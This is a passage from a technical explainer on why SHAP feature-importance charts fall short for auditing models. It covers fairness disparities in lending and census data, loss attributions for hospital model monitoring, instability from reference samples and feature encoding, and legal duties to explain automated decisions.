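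Chang, Fishman and Neel (2023), in *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, search for the subgroups without first ranking the features. They look for the subgroup, defined by a combination of protected attributes such as ethnicity, age and sex, in which a feature's average attribution differs most from its average in the whole dataset. The number of combinations grows too fast to check them all, so their algorithm repeatedly trains a classifier to select people with high or low attributions and adjusts a penalty until the selected group has the required size. They then recalculate the difference on data not used in the search, to guard against groups that stand out only by chance.

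In a model of reoffending trained on COMPAS data, age had an average attribution of 0.012 overall but 0.41 in a subgroup that made up 4% of the data and was defined mainly by being Asian American. Across the experiments, defining subgroups by a combination of attributes revealed larger differences than using one attribute at a time in about half of the cases.

These averages are signed, so positive and negative attributions cancel. Age's average is about 0.40 higher in the subgroup than in the whole dataset, which means that age raised the subgroup's predictions by that much more, on average, than it raised everyone's. This difference is more informative than the ratio of the two averages, which is about 34, because the signed mean for a whole population is usually close to zero. If age instead raised half of a subgroup's scores by 0.4 and lowered the other half's by the same amount, the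 signed average would be zero and the search would miss the subgroup. The algorithm only requires one number per person that can be summed, so an auditor could also run it on absolute attributions.

Chang and colleagues caution that a large difference does not prove bias. It may arise partly because the feature is correlated with the attributes that define the subgroup. They recommend using the results to decide where to investigate further.

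## Why importance does not measure error or discrimination

A chart of mean absolute attributions shows which features move a model's scores. Readers can easily misread it as also showing which features make the scores wrong or put a group of people at a disadvantage. The chart can't show either, because it contains no information about what actually happened to each person or how the scores differ between groups.

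### One explanation for a right and a wrong prediction

The formula for an attribution uses the model, the person's features and the reference data, but not the true outcome. If two applicants have the same income, debts and payment history, a model gives them the same score and the same attributions, even if one later repays the loan and the other defaults.

A loss attribution does use the outcome. Suppose two patients both have a fever and a cough, and the original model gives each an 80% probability of disease. Only one has the disease. Errors here are in squared percentage points, and a positive loss attribution means the feature reduced the error.

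| | Patient with the disease | Patient without it |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution of fever | 30 | 30 |
| Attribution of cough | 30 | 30 |
| Squared error of the average prediction (20%) | 6,400 | 400 |
| Squared error of the model's prediction (80%) | 400 | 6,400 |
| Loss attribution of fever | 3,000 | −3,000 |
| Loss attribution of cough | 3,000 | −3,000 |

The second patient's negative loss attributions don't prove that the model is faulty. If the model's probabilities are right, one in five patients with both symptoms is healthy, and the average loss attribution across all patients with both symptoms is 0.8 × 3,000 − 0.2 × 3,000 = 1,800 for each symptom. To find a fault, an analyst has to average loss attributions over many cases and look for a change in the average.

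### Three faults in a hospital's data

Lundberg and colleagues built a model to predict how long each patient would spend in the operating room, which would help a hospital schedule surgery. They used four years of records from two large hospitals, covering 147,000 procedures and 2,185 features. They trained the model on the first year and ran it on the next three as if the hospitals were using it.

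The usual way to monitor such a model is to plot its average error over time. The error rose, as expected, when the model moved from its training data to new cases, then had short spikes that were hard to tell from chance. The researchers also plotted the loss attributions of individual features over time. In their plots, a positive number means the feature increased the error, which is the opposite of the sign convention in the table above.

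They introduced the first fault themselves by swapping the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 in the last third of the records. The overall error didn't visibly change, because the two rooms handled only a small share of the procedures. But the loss attributions for room 6 clearly shifted from negative to positive when the swap began. Monitoring the input data might also have missed the fault, since swapping the labels of two equally busy rooms doesn't change how often each label appears.

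The second fault was real, and nobody had noticed it while cleaning the data. The loss attributions for general anaesthesia spiked shortly after the simulated deployment began. When the researchers checked the hospital system, they found that the field for the type of anaesthesia was blank for some procedures at one hospital. The software normally filled it in from another note, but a configuration problem had temporarily broken the link.

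In the third case, the data were correct but the procedures had changed. One feature marked procedures for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that doctors can treat by destroying small areas of heart tissue. The feature reduced the model's error at first, but gradually became less useful and eventually increased the error. The hospital had started using a catheter that freezes the tissue instead of burning it point by point. Better burning catheters and specialised staff also saved time, so the procedures became much shorter than those the model had been trained on. Ordinary attributions could not have revealed this, because the same model and inputs give the same attributions however long the operation takes.

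Loss attributions also showed when a feature was most useful. The starting time of a procedure reduced the error most just after 7:30 and 8:30 in the morning, when the hospitals scheduled long planned operations.

The experiment is good evidence that loss attributions can expose faults that aren't visible in the overall error, but it doesn't show how many false alarms they would raise. The researchers knew where the planted fault was, and they reported on three features out of 2,185. If an analyst tested every feature for a change at the 5% significance level, about 109 would raise an alarm by chance. The atrial fibrillation result is unlikely to be due to chance, because the difference between early and late procedures had a p-value of 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁹. Loss attributions also can't be computed until the outcome is known. A hospital learns how long an operation took on the same day, but a bank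 may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults.

### A gap in approvals without the protected attribute

A model with low error can still disadvantage a group, especially if the recorded outcomes reflect past discrimination. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) distinguishes two legal concepts that apply to US lending. Disparate treatment means using a protected attribute such as race, or a proxy for it, to make decisions. Disparate impact means a seemingly neutral process leads to different outcomes for different groups.

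Suppose a bank has equal numbers of applicants from two ethnic groups, A and B. In group A, 80% live in the north of the city and the rest in the south, compared with 20% in the north for group B. In both groups, half the applicants in each part of the city have a steady job. The bank's model gives 60 points for a northern postcode and 30 for a steady job, and the bank approves anyone with at least 60 points. It therefore approves everyone in the north and nobody in the south, or 80% of group A and 20% of group B. The model doesn't use ethnicity, so ethnicity has an attribution of zero for every applicant under the interventional value function.

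Leaving out the protected attribute is known as fairness through unawareness. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) calls it ineffective because other features contain the same information. For example, a name on a CV can reveal a person's gender, as can a combination of features such as a browsing history.

The conditional value function does detect the link between ethnicity and postcode if the analyst adds a column for ethnicity. Learning that an applicant belongs to group A raises the expected score by 18 points if the postcode is still unknown, and by nothing if it is known. Ethnicity therefore has an attribution of 9 for group A and −9 for group B. But a bar of length 9 doesn't show the 60-point gap in approval rates, and it ranks below the bar of length 15 for a steady job, which doesn't contribute to the gap.

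A conditional attribution can also be zero even when the groups' scores differ. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, gives an example in which the score depends on one feature with the values −2, −1, 1 and 2, all equally common, and the protected attribute is the square of that feature. If the score equals the feature, both groups have an average score of 0. Learning someone's group therefore never changes the expected score, so the protected attribute gets zero attribution for everyone. Yet a bank that approved applicants with scores above 1.5 would approve half of one group and none of the other.

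### A longer bar and a smaller gap

Now suppose the bank gives every applicant in group B an extra 30 points. Those in the south who have a steady job now reach 60 points, so group B's approval rate rises from 20% to 60%, while group A's stays at 80%. The gap between the groups shrinks from 60 percentage points to 20, but the bar for ethnicity grows from 0 to 15. If the bank removed the extra points because an auditor wanted a shorter bar, the gap would return to 60 percentage points.

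The extra points may still be unlawful, because the bank now treats applicants differently according to their ethnicity. A nonzero interventional attribution is relevant to that question because it proves that the model uses the attribute. But it doesn't show which group benefits, or whether using the attribute widens or narrows the gap in outcomes.

Training can produce the same pattern. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025) reports that optimising a model for equal outcomes makes it favour disadvantaged groups, which offsets the bias towards advantaged groups in the data.

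### Dividing the gap among the features

To find out which features produce the gap, an auditor can explain the scores of group B with group A as the reference data. By efficiency, each person's attributions then add up to that person's score minus the average score in group A. Averaging over everyone in group B gives

$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\phi_i^{A}(X)\mid B\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[f(X)\mid B\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[f(X)\mid A\right]$$

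where $\phi_i^{A}$ is the attribution of feature $i$ with group A as the reference data. The signed means over group B therefore divide the difference in average scores among the features.

The bank's model only adds up points, so a feature's share is its points times the difference between the groups in how common the feature is. For the northern postcode, this is 60 × (0.2 − 0.8) = −36. The table compares these shares with the bars, which use all applicants as the reference data.

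| | Original model: bar | Share of the gap | With extra points: bar | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 30 | −36 | 30 | −36 |
| Steady job | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Ethnicity | 0 | 0 | 15 | +30 |
| **Difference in average scores** | | −36 | | −6 |

A steady job affects every applicant's score but contributes nothing to the gap, because it is equally common in both groups. The share for ethnicity is positive, so the auditor can see that the extra points offset most of the disadvantage from the postcode.

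*Explainability for fair machine learning* obtains the same total by using the whole population as the reference data and defining a feature's share as the difference between its signed means in the two groups. With the interventional value function, each feature's share is also the same as before, because comparisons within each group cancel and only those between the groups remain.

The researchers tested the method on a neural network that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. The average predicted probability differed by 0.193 between men and women. They then trained the network further, penalizing any change in its output when they switched a person's sex. The attribution to sex fell to zero, but the gap fell only to 0.184, and the two versions made the same prediction in more than 98% of the test cases. The network now relied on marital status and a feature describing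 the person's relationship to others in the household instead of sex.

A company could present the zero for sex as evidence of fairness. It could move the shares from one feature to another, as happened here, but it could not make them add up to zero without closing the gap in average predictions. The researchers also trained a correction that made the predictions fairer. In the corrected model, sex and household relationship almost exactly offset the effects of marital status and the other features, much like the bank's extra points.

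A difference in average scores may partly reflect a real difference in risk. The same paper therefore has a version of its method that compares only people with the same actual outcome. For example, among applicants who repaid, it can attribute the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities of repayment to individual features. This version requires known outcomes, as loss attributions do.

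### What the group average leaves out

Each share is still a signed average, so a feature's opposite effects on different members of group B can cancel. An auditor who suspects that the model disadvantages older women in group B, for example, has to repeat the calculation for those women alone.

The decomposition also concerns average scores, which can differ much less than approval rates. With the extra points, the bank's average scores differ by only 6 points, while its approval rates differ by 20 percentage points. In a more extreme example from Ferrara, the score is $x_1-x_2$, where each feature is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. One group consists of the people whose two values are equal, and the other of everyone else. The first group always scores 0, while half of the second group scores 1 and the other half −1. Both groups average 0, and every feature's share is zero.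 If the bank approves only positive scores, it approves half of the second group and nobody in the first.

The auditor can reveal this gap by decomposing the decision, coded as 1 or 0, instead of the score. Each of the two features then accounts for 25 percentage points.

### Comparing whole distributions of attributions

*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024) identified seven typical claims in 175 articles about how explanations help make models fair, and raised important caveats about them. More recent studies have tested how well attributions detect unfair treatment.

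Ferrara's thesis includes a test, developed with Carlos Mougan and others, that doesn't rely on averages. Under this test, equal treatment means that a person's attributions, taken together, are statistically independent of the person's group. Since the attributions add up to the score minus the average score, equal treatment implies that both groups have the same distribution of scores. The converse is false. If one feature favours group A and another favours group B by the same amount, the two groups can have the same distribution of scores even though their attributions differ.

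The test uses a second model, the Equal Treatment Inspector, to predict a person's group from the attributions of all features except the protected one. The researchers train the original model on one third of the data and the inspector on another, then test the inspector on the rest. They measure its success by the AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

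In simulations with 10,000 cases, one feature was correlated with the protected attribute. The inspector's AUC rose with the correlation when the outcome depended on that feature and stayed near 0.5 when it didn't. In the latter case, inspectors that used the raw features raised false alarms. With US census data on income, the attributions distinguished racial groups better than the predictions did, and education contributed most to the difference.

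These results show that the inspector can ignore a proxy the model doesn't use. But if a credit model uses only the number of late payments, each attribution is that number on a different scale, and the inspector will flag the model whenever the groups differ in late payments, whether or not using them is justified.

An AUC of 0.5 does not prove equal treatment either. The inspector in the experiments was a logistic regression, which adds up the attributions with fixed weights. In the $x_1-x_2$ example, this inspector could do no better than guess, even though the two attributions together identify everyone's group.

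### Attributions compared with direct tests

*FairLint-DL* (Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari, 2026) describes a tool that trains a neural network on a developer's dataset and checks it for bias. On 1994 US census data, race had a mean absolute attribution of 0.010, compared with 0.891 for education and 0.690 for age. Yet the network predicted a high income for one racial group at 0.564 times the rate for the other. In employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of disparate impact.

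Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari suggest that race affected the predictions through correlated features. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. The ratio comes from 500 people, and the tool divides each protected attribute into two groups. They acknowledge that this is unsuitable for attributes with more than two categories, such as race in this dataset.

They also report that 96% of the 500 people faced individual discrimination, but this figure is less convincing. To calculate it, the tool varies a person's protected attributes, averages the predicted probabilities, and measures the uncertainty of that average. A model that gave everyone a probability of 50%, whatever their race, would get the worst possible result.

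In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) compared 16 variants of explanation methods, including a Shapley method, on models that detect hate speech. They measured bias in a prediction directly, by replacing words that refer to one group with words for another and recording how much the predicted probability changed. They then checked whether those words had larger attributions in the predictions that changed more.

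The best methods were good at finding biased predictions. In one test with 4,000 comments, the researchers flagged the half in which a gradient-based method gave the largest attributions to words about race. Replacing those words changed the predicted probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the flagged half and 0.09 in the rest. The most successful methods, none of which were Shapley methods, measured the size of the model's response to a word or removed the word.

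Attributions were much less reliable for choosing the fairest of several models. No explanation method consistently did as well as simply replacing the words in a few hundred validation comments and measuring the change. Word replacement ranked the larger language models perfectly, and it often requires less computation. Wang and colleagues think attributions may be hard to compare across models because training a model to be less biased can also change its attributions. Neither attributions nor word replacement predicted differences in error rates between groups better than chance.

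These experiments were easier than a typical audit of a lender because the researchers knew which words referred to a group. In a credit file, the auditor first has to work out which features are proxies, and correlated features make this harder. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives the example of a model in which postcode is the third most important feature. Retraining with a different random seed could move postcode to eighth and income to third. For pairs of correlated features with similar importance, the paper compares the reliability of auditing one model to a coin flip and recommends averaging over several trained models.

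Averaging importance over models trained with different seeds makes sense if the auditor wants to know what the data and the training method tend to produce. But applicants are scored by one particular model. If that model relies on postcode, their scores depend on postcode, even if another seed would have produced a model that doesn't use it.

### Attributions as a first screen

Within one model, large attributions can help an auditor decide what to test first. In hate-speech detection, the predictions flagged this way contained nearly all of the measured bias. The auditor can then change the relevant feature and run the model again, or compare outcomes between groups. However, a small attribution does not rule out a problem. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that explanations cannot reliably certify the fairness of a model whose workings are hidden.

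To look for proxies, the auditor also needs to know which features carry information about a group. Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, proposes a test for this that doesn't involve the model. It divides a feature's values into regions and finds the region with the highest share of group members. This can reveal a feature that identifies only a small part of a group, which an overall correlation may miss. The feature counts as a proxy if the share reaches the threshold

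$$T=\frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the group's share of the whole population and $B$ is the strength of evidence required. $B$ is a Bayes factor, which compares how common the region's values are inside and outside the group. With $B=19$, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half of the population and 37% for one that makes up 3%. A fixed threshold of 95% would require much stronger evidence for the smaller group, with a Bayes factor of about 614.

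An auditor could give priority to features that pass this test and also have large attributions, because the model uses them and they can reveal a person's group. But only features that strongly identify a group pass it, and a weaker proxy can also do a lot of harm. In the lending example, a southern postcode is four times as common in group B as in group A, so its Bayes factor is only 4. An auditor who required a Bayes factor of at least 19 would not flag the postcode, although it is the only reason the bank approves 80% of one group and 20% of the other.

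## How sampling, reference data and feature encoding change the ranking

Postcode can move up or down a credit model's importance chart even when the model isn't retrained, because the ranking depends on which people are in the sample, how the analyst coded the features, and what the software draws at random. Some of this variation is noise, which shrinks when the software runs longer or uses more data. The rest comes from the analyst's choices, such as which reference population to use. Analysts who choose differently compute different quantities, so running the software longer won't make their charts agree.

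| Source of variation | How it enters the calculation | Does explaining more people remove it? | Noise or choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sets of features | The software estimates each attribution from a sample of marginal contributions | From signed averages, but not from the bars | Noise |
| Reference sample | It supplies the replacement values for everyone | No | The population is a choice, the rows drawn from it are noise |
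| Explained sample | It determines whose attributions the analyst averages | Yes | The population is a choice, the people drawn from it are noise |
| Retraining | It changes the model | No | Neither, if the audit concerns one particular model |
| Coding | It determines what counts as one feature | No | Choice |

### Errors that averaging leaves in the bars

When the software samples sets of features, its estimate of a person's attribution can be too high or too low. Over many people, these errors cancel in a signed average but not in the bars, which average absolute values. Suppose a feature's true attribution is 0.5 or −0.5 for everyone, and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The feature's bar would then be about 0.90 instead of 0.5, and explaining more people would not lower it. A feature with true attributions of 5 or −5 and the same errors would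 still have a bar of almost exactly 5.

Noise therefore lengthens short bars much more than long ones, and can rank a feature above another that the software estimates more precisely. Sampling more sets for each person reduces this noise. An analyst who uses the root mean square can also apply Gnasso's correction and multiply two independent estimates of each attribution instead of squaring one.

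The reference sample causes a different kind of error, because everyone's attributions use the same rows. Samples of 100 are common in the software's official tutorials, according to Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. Take the linear credit model that adds 40 points for a past bankruptcy and 4 points for renting a home, and suppose that 2% of applicants have been bankrupt and half of them rent. If a share $q$ of the reference sample has been bankrupt, the attribution is $40(1-q)$ for applicants with a bankruptcy and $-40q$ for the others. The bar is

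$$0.02\times 40(1-q)+0.98\times 40q = 0.8+38.4q$$

| Bankruptcies among 100 reference people | Share of samples | Bar for bankruptcy | Bar for renting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 0.80 | 2 |
| 1 | 27% | 1.18 | 2 |
| 2 | 27% | 1.57 | 2 |
| 3 | 18% | 1.95 | 2 |
| 4 or more | 14% | 2.34 or more | 2 |

Bankruptcy ranks above renting in about one sample in seven, even though the arithmetic is exact and even if the chart covers every applicant. With 10,000 reference people, the bar for bankruptcy would nearly always be between 1.46 and 1.67, and renting would rank higher.

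A larger sample doesn't settle which population to draw from. If the bank draws its reference data from approved applicants and never approves anyone with a bankruptcy, the bar for bankruptcy is 0.8 in every run. If it uses past defaulters, a fifth of whom had been bankrupt, the bar is about 8.5.

Explaining only a sample of people adds ordinary sampling error. If the model and reference data are fixed and the attributions are exact, each bar is a simple average, so the usual standard error applies. With all applicants as the reference data, the attribution of bankruptcy has a size of 39.2 for 2% of people and 0.8 for the rest. If the analyst explains 500 people, the 95% interval for the bar is roughly 1.1 to 2.0. With 50,000 people, it is 1.52 to 1.62. Neither interval accounts for error from the reference sample.

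### Five explanations of the same prediction

Hwang, Lee and colleagues measured how much the explanation of one prediction varies between runs. In one set of runs, they kept the trained model and the person fixed and drew a new 100-row reference sample five times. In another, they kept the explanation settings fixed and retrained the model with different random seeds. They tested decision trees, random forests, XGBoost and two kinds of neural network.

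The table shows the results of redrawing the reference sample for the FT-Transformer, a neural network that had the highest rates of change in the top three features. Five runs give ten pairs to compare for each person.

| Dataset | Rows | Features | People whose top feature changed in at least one of five runs | Pairs of runs with different top features | Pairs of runs with different top threes |
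|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 8% | 4% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 11% | 6% | 30% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | – | – | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 68% | 43% | 49% |

On German Credit and Diabetes, the rankings differed mostly in second and third place. On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset about borrowers' financial difficulties, even the leading feature often changed. A newer way of choosing a representative reference sample reduced the share of pairs with different leading features from 43% to 32%.

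The attribution values changed little. Hwang and colleagues suggest that many features have similar attributions, so a small shift can reorder them. The ranking can be unstable even when the model is confident in its prediction. The model gave one German Credit applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk, but no feature was among the top three in more than three of the five runs. The number of existing credits ranked anywhere from second to eleventh. This applicant was an extreme case. The median applicant had three features that stayed in the top three in at least four runs.

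To judge whether such changes are large, the researchers compared them with two random baselines. The baseline for attribution sizes is the typical distance between two random divisions of a fixed total among the features. Almost no pair of runs differed by more than that, but this is weak evidence of stability, because two runs of the same calculation should be far closer to each other than two random divisions are.

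The baseline for the rankings starts from one ordering and shuffles it slightly in two independent ways. Hwang and colleagues chose the amount of shuffling to roughly match what they had observed. The resulting threshold was lower than the smallest possible change in a top three, so any two lists that differed by even one feature exceeded it. The raw percentages are therefore more informative than the comparison with the baseline, which the researchers describe as a reference scale, not a significance test.

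Some of the disagreement is noise that larger reference samples reduce. On Give Me Some Credit, using 1,600 rows instead of 100 cut the share of pairs with different top-three features from 49% to 19%. On Diabetes, using all 313 training rows cut it to almost zero. But on German Credit, 9% to 13% of pairs still differed for the two neural networks when most methods used all 790 training rows. The likely reason is the number of features. With eight features, the software evaluated all 256 possible sets. With sixteen, it evaluated at most 1,024 of the 65,536, so the random choice of sets still affected the results.

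Removing this noise takes a lot of computation. Explaining the model's predictions for 9,000 people once, with 100 reference rows, took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, and using 1,600 rows requires sixteen times as many model evaluations.

Replacing the reference data with the centres of a few clusters of similar people takes less computation. This made repeated runs agree much better but changed the results. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89% of the top threes differed from those computed with the full training data, compared with 6% for ordinary random samples. Cluster centres define a different value function, so stability between runs doesn't show that an explanation matches the one the analyst intended.

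On the two small datasets, retraining the model usually changed the explanations more than redrawing the reference sample did, but on the two large ones it usually changed them less. With less data, more models can perform equally well while using different features. The retrained models may work differently, so differences between their explanations are not necessarily errors.

The study compared explanations of single predictions and did not measure how often the order of the bars in a global chart changed. Averaging over many people should make that order more stable, but should not remove errors that all the explanations share because they use the same reference sample. The top-three frequency, one of the alternative rankings that Okeson and colleagues tested, is calculated from individual ranks, so instability in those ranks affects it directly.

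### One feature in several columns

Most models need numeric inputs, so analysts convert categorical features, such as region or occupation, into numbers. One-hot encoding gives each category its own column, with 1 for people in that category and 0 for everyone else. The software then treats each column as a separate feature unless the analyst groups them.

Suppose a quarter of a bank's applicants live in each of four regions. The bank's model gives 12 points for the north, 4 for the east, −4 for the south and −12 for the west. It also gives 10 points for a steady job, which half of the applicants have. If region is encoded as one feature, its interventional attributions are 12, 4, −4 and −12, and its bar, their mean absolute value, is 8. The bar for a steady job is 5, so region ranks first.

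With one-hot columns, the attribution of the north column is 12 × ¾ = 9 for applicants in the north and −12 × ¼ = −3 for everyone else. Its bar is 4.5, and no other region column has a longer bar. A steady job now ranks first, although no applicant's score has changed.

Analysts often leave out one of the columns because the others determine it. If the bank leaves out the west column, it can keep every score the same by giving 24 points for the north, 16 for the east and 8 for the south, and subtracting 12 from everyone's total.

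| | Four region columns | West column left out |
|---|---|---|
| North | 4.5 | 9 |
| East | 1.5 | 6 |
| South | 1.5 | 3 |
| West | 4.5 | – |
| Steady job | 5 | 5 |
| Region, adding the bars | 12 | 18 |
| **Region, adding the signed attributions first** | **8** | **8** |

Leaving out the west ranks the north and the east above a steady job. Adding up the region bars doesn't help, because the total depends on the coding and is too large under both codings. The analyst should instead add each applicant's signed region attributions before taking the absolute value. An applicant in the north has region attributions of 9, −1, 1 and 3 under the first coding and 18, −4 and −2 under the second. Both sets add up to 12, the attribution that region has as a single feature.

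This works exactly because the model only adds up points. If features interact, the sum can be wrong. For example, the hospital's fever column and its duplicate together received fewer points under the conditional value function than fever had received alone.

Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, attribute the problem to splitting a feature into columns, which adds participants to the game and changes every participant's share. They prove that treating the columns as one participant, so that all of them become known together, restores the original attributions of all features. In their test of a model with one categorical and three continuous features, the sum of the categorical feature's column attributions for one person changed sign with the coding, and often had the opposite sign to the correct value. *On marginal feature attributions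 of tree-based models* (2023) calls adding up the columns' Shapley values a "common misconception".

*groupShapley* (2021) offers column grouping in an R package, and *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) extends the fast algorithm for trees so that it always replaces the columns of a group together. Another solution is to make the encoding part of the model, so that the explanation software receives only the original features. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) does this for a classifier with 12 features, which would otherwise have had 106 one-hot columns, 15 of them for occupation. This also prevents the software from creating records with two occupations or none, although it can still combine an occupation with an unrealistic age.

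Some recodings leave the attributions unchanged. Amoukou and colleagues show that this happens when an analyst replaces income with its logarithm and adjusts the model so that every score stays the same. The logarithm keeps all the information in one column. But retraining on the new column may produce a different model.

### Grouping ages and ethnic categories

Analysts also replace exact values with ranges, such as ages 30 to 39, or merge small categories. Unlike taking a logarithm, this removes information.

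In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) grouped ages in census data on 46,144 people in Virginia and retrained an XGBoost model of income for each grouping. The fewer age ranges they used, the smaller the average attribution of age. Where age had been a person's most important feature, it often fell by three to five places, and in some people's rankings it moved by as many as 20. The dataset has only eight features, so a shift of 20 places is possible only if the ranking lists one-hot columns separately. Part of age's apparent instability therefore comes from how the researchers coded the other features.

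They also replaced four racial categories with two, one for a single group and one for everyone else. The average attribution of race fell whichever group they singled out. When the categories were white and everyone else, the average fell slightly, but the share of people for whom race was the most important feature fell sharply. When they were Asian and everyone else, both measures fell considerably. Yet among the few people for whom race still ranked first, its average attribution was larger than before.

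A shorter bar after retraining may be accurate. Suppose risk depends only on age and is 30 at ages 25 and 55 but 10 at ages 35 and 45, with all four ages equally common. The bar for age is 10. If the bank uses two ranges, under 40 and over 40, the average risk is 20 in both. A model trained on these ranges gives everyone a score of 20, so the bar for age is zero. If the bank instead uses three ranges, with the youngest and oldest each separate from the middle two ages, the bar is 10 again. The location of the boundaries can matter as much as their number.

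*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* separates the effect of grouping ages from that of retraining. It keeps the classifier fixed and replaces each input age with the midpoint of its range, using three, five or ten ranges. The attributions then explain the classifier and the rounding together, and this combination may behave differently from the classifier alone.

Grouping continuous values into categories may change global rankings less than individual ones. *From Continuous Predictors to Clinical Thresholds* (2026) compares models that predict how stroke patients will recover, using either continuous measurements or categories taken from clinical guidelines. In three groups of patients who had received different treatments, the two types of model shared eight, ten and seven of their top ten features by mean absolute attribution. Age and a standard score of stroke severity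 were among the top predictors in all six models. But blood glucose dropped out of the top ranks in the models that used categories, while diabetes and high blood lipids became more prominent. Glucose is correlated with these conditions, so they could provide some of the same predictive information.

No amount of computation can show which coding is right, and providers can also make such choices in order to mislead an auditor.

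### Attaching uncertainty to a ranking

Several recent methods add intervals or tests to global summaries, but they measure the uncertainty of different quantities. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* provides intervals for the mean absolute attribution under the true relationship between the features and the outcome. An estimated model differs from that relationship, and averaging its absolute attributions carries over the error, so the method adds correction terms to remove most of it.

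The absolute value causes a further difficulty because it has a sharp corner at zero, where many people's attributions may lie. The usual theory requires a smooth function, so the method replaces $|\phi|$ with

$$|\phi|\tanh(\beta|\phi|)$$

which is smooth enough at zero and almost equal to $|\phi|$ elsewhere. As the sample grows, $\beta$ must increase fast enough to remove the difference but slowly enough to keep the estimate stable. The resulting interval suits a researcher who wants to know how strongly smoking is related to a disease. An auditor who wants to know how much one bank's model uses postcode has a different target.

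Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *ϕ-Table*, describe the fitted model itself. Their method works in three steps:

1. Rank the features by mean absolute attribution and keep the top few.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts the model's output from these features, with all variables rescaled to a standard deviation of 1.
3. Report each feature's bar and coefficient, with a standard error, a confidence interval and a p-value.

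The table also shows the regression's fidelity, the share of the variance in the model's output that the regression reproduces. In the original fever-and-cough model, fever and cough each have a coefficient of 0.58, and the fidelity is two thirds. The remaining third comes from the interaction between the symptoms. An analyst can see from these numbers, but not from the two bars of 20, that both symptoms raise the score and that a linear description leaves out something important.

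The confidence intervals apply to the coefficients, not to the lengths or order of the bars. They treat the selected features as fixed. If the table has room for five features and the fifth and sixth have nearly equal bars, the intervals don't reflect the chance that another sample would have selected the sixth. The method also resamples the explained people to measure how much the coefficients vary, but it refits the regression with the same features each time. Kim and colleagues designed the table for models that predict a number, such as a price, rather than a category.

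*How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a feature's attribution helps to predict the actual outcome when the combined attribution of all the other features is known. The test uses attributions for people who were not in the training data. Once the model is fixed, it treats each person's attributions as an independent draw from one distribution.

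They propose two tests. The first regresses the outcome on the attributions, with and without the feature in question, and compares how well the two versions fit. It assumes that training maximised a likelihood, a standard measure of fit, and that the attributions are on the scale on which the model adds up effects. The second test groups people whose other attributions have similar totals, then shuffles the feature's attributions or the outcomes within each group. The feature passes if its real association with the outcome is stronger than nearly all the shuffled ones. This test needs fewer assumptions but may miss weaker effects, and it relies on the people within each group being similar enough.

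The researchers applied the tests to a model of relapse-free survival in colorectal cancer, which they trained on 676 patients and evaluated on 169. The model's C-index, the probability that it correctly orders two patients by risk, was 0.754, compared with 0.5 for guessing. They used the Shapley formula to divide this difference among the features.

| Feature | Contribution to the C-index | p-value in the first test |
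|---|---|---|
| Genes | 0.130 | 0.00002 |
| Tumour stage | 0.091 | 0.0000002 |
| Age | 0.021 | 0.29 |
| Gender | 0.010 | 0.045 |
| Tumour site | 0.002 | 0.76 |

Genes contributed more than tumour stage but had a larger p-value, and gender was significant although it contributed less than age. Ranking the features by p-value therefore gives a different order from ranking them by importance. Gender was also no longer significant when the researchers counted only the orderings in which genes come before tumour stage, as its p-value rose to 0.16.

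Both tests keep the trained model fixed, so they don't show whether a model trained on other patients would rely on the same features. They also can't detect an error that the reference sample introduces into every patient's attributions.

The tests' main limitation for an auditor is that, like SAGE, they concern the outcome. If ethnicity is unrelated to repayment, they will usually find no significant effect for it, even if the bank's model uses it in every decision.

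## What an audit must show and how to design one

Whether an importance chart is the right evidence depends on what the auditor has to establish, which the law often determines. Some legal duties concern a system as a whole, but others concern one decision about one person, and a summary over thousands of people can't fulfil those.

### Duties to explain

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right to an explanation when a company makes a decision by automated means alone and the decision significantly affects them. The Court of Justice of the European Union set out what the explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked why, the agency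 told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that indicated very good credit standing, which contradicted the refusal.

The Court held that she has a right to an explanation of the mechanism and of its result in her own case. The agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. But the national court could accept an explanation of how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

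A Shapley attribution doesn't provide that information. In the fever-and-cough example, fever has an attribution of 30, but the patient's score would fall by 80 without the fever. A chart of mean absolute attributions is even further from what the Court described, since it contains nothing about the person who asked.

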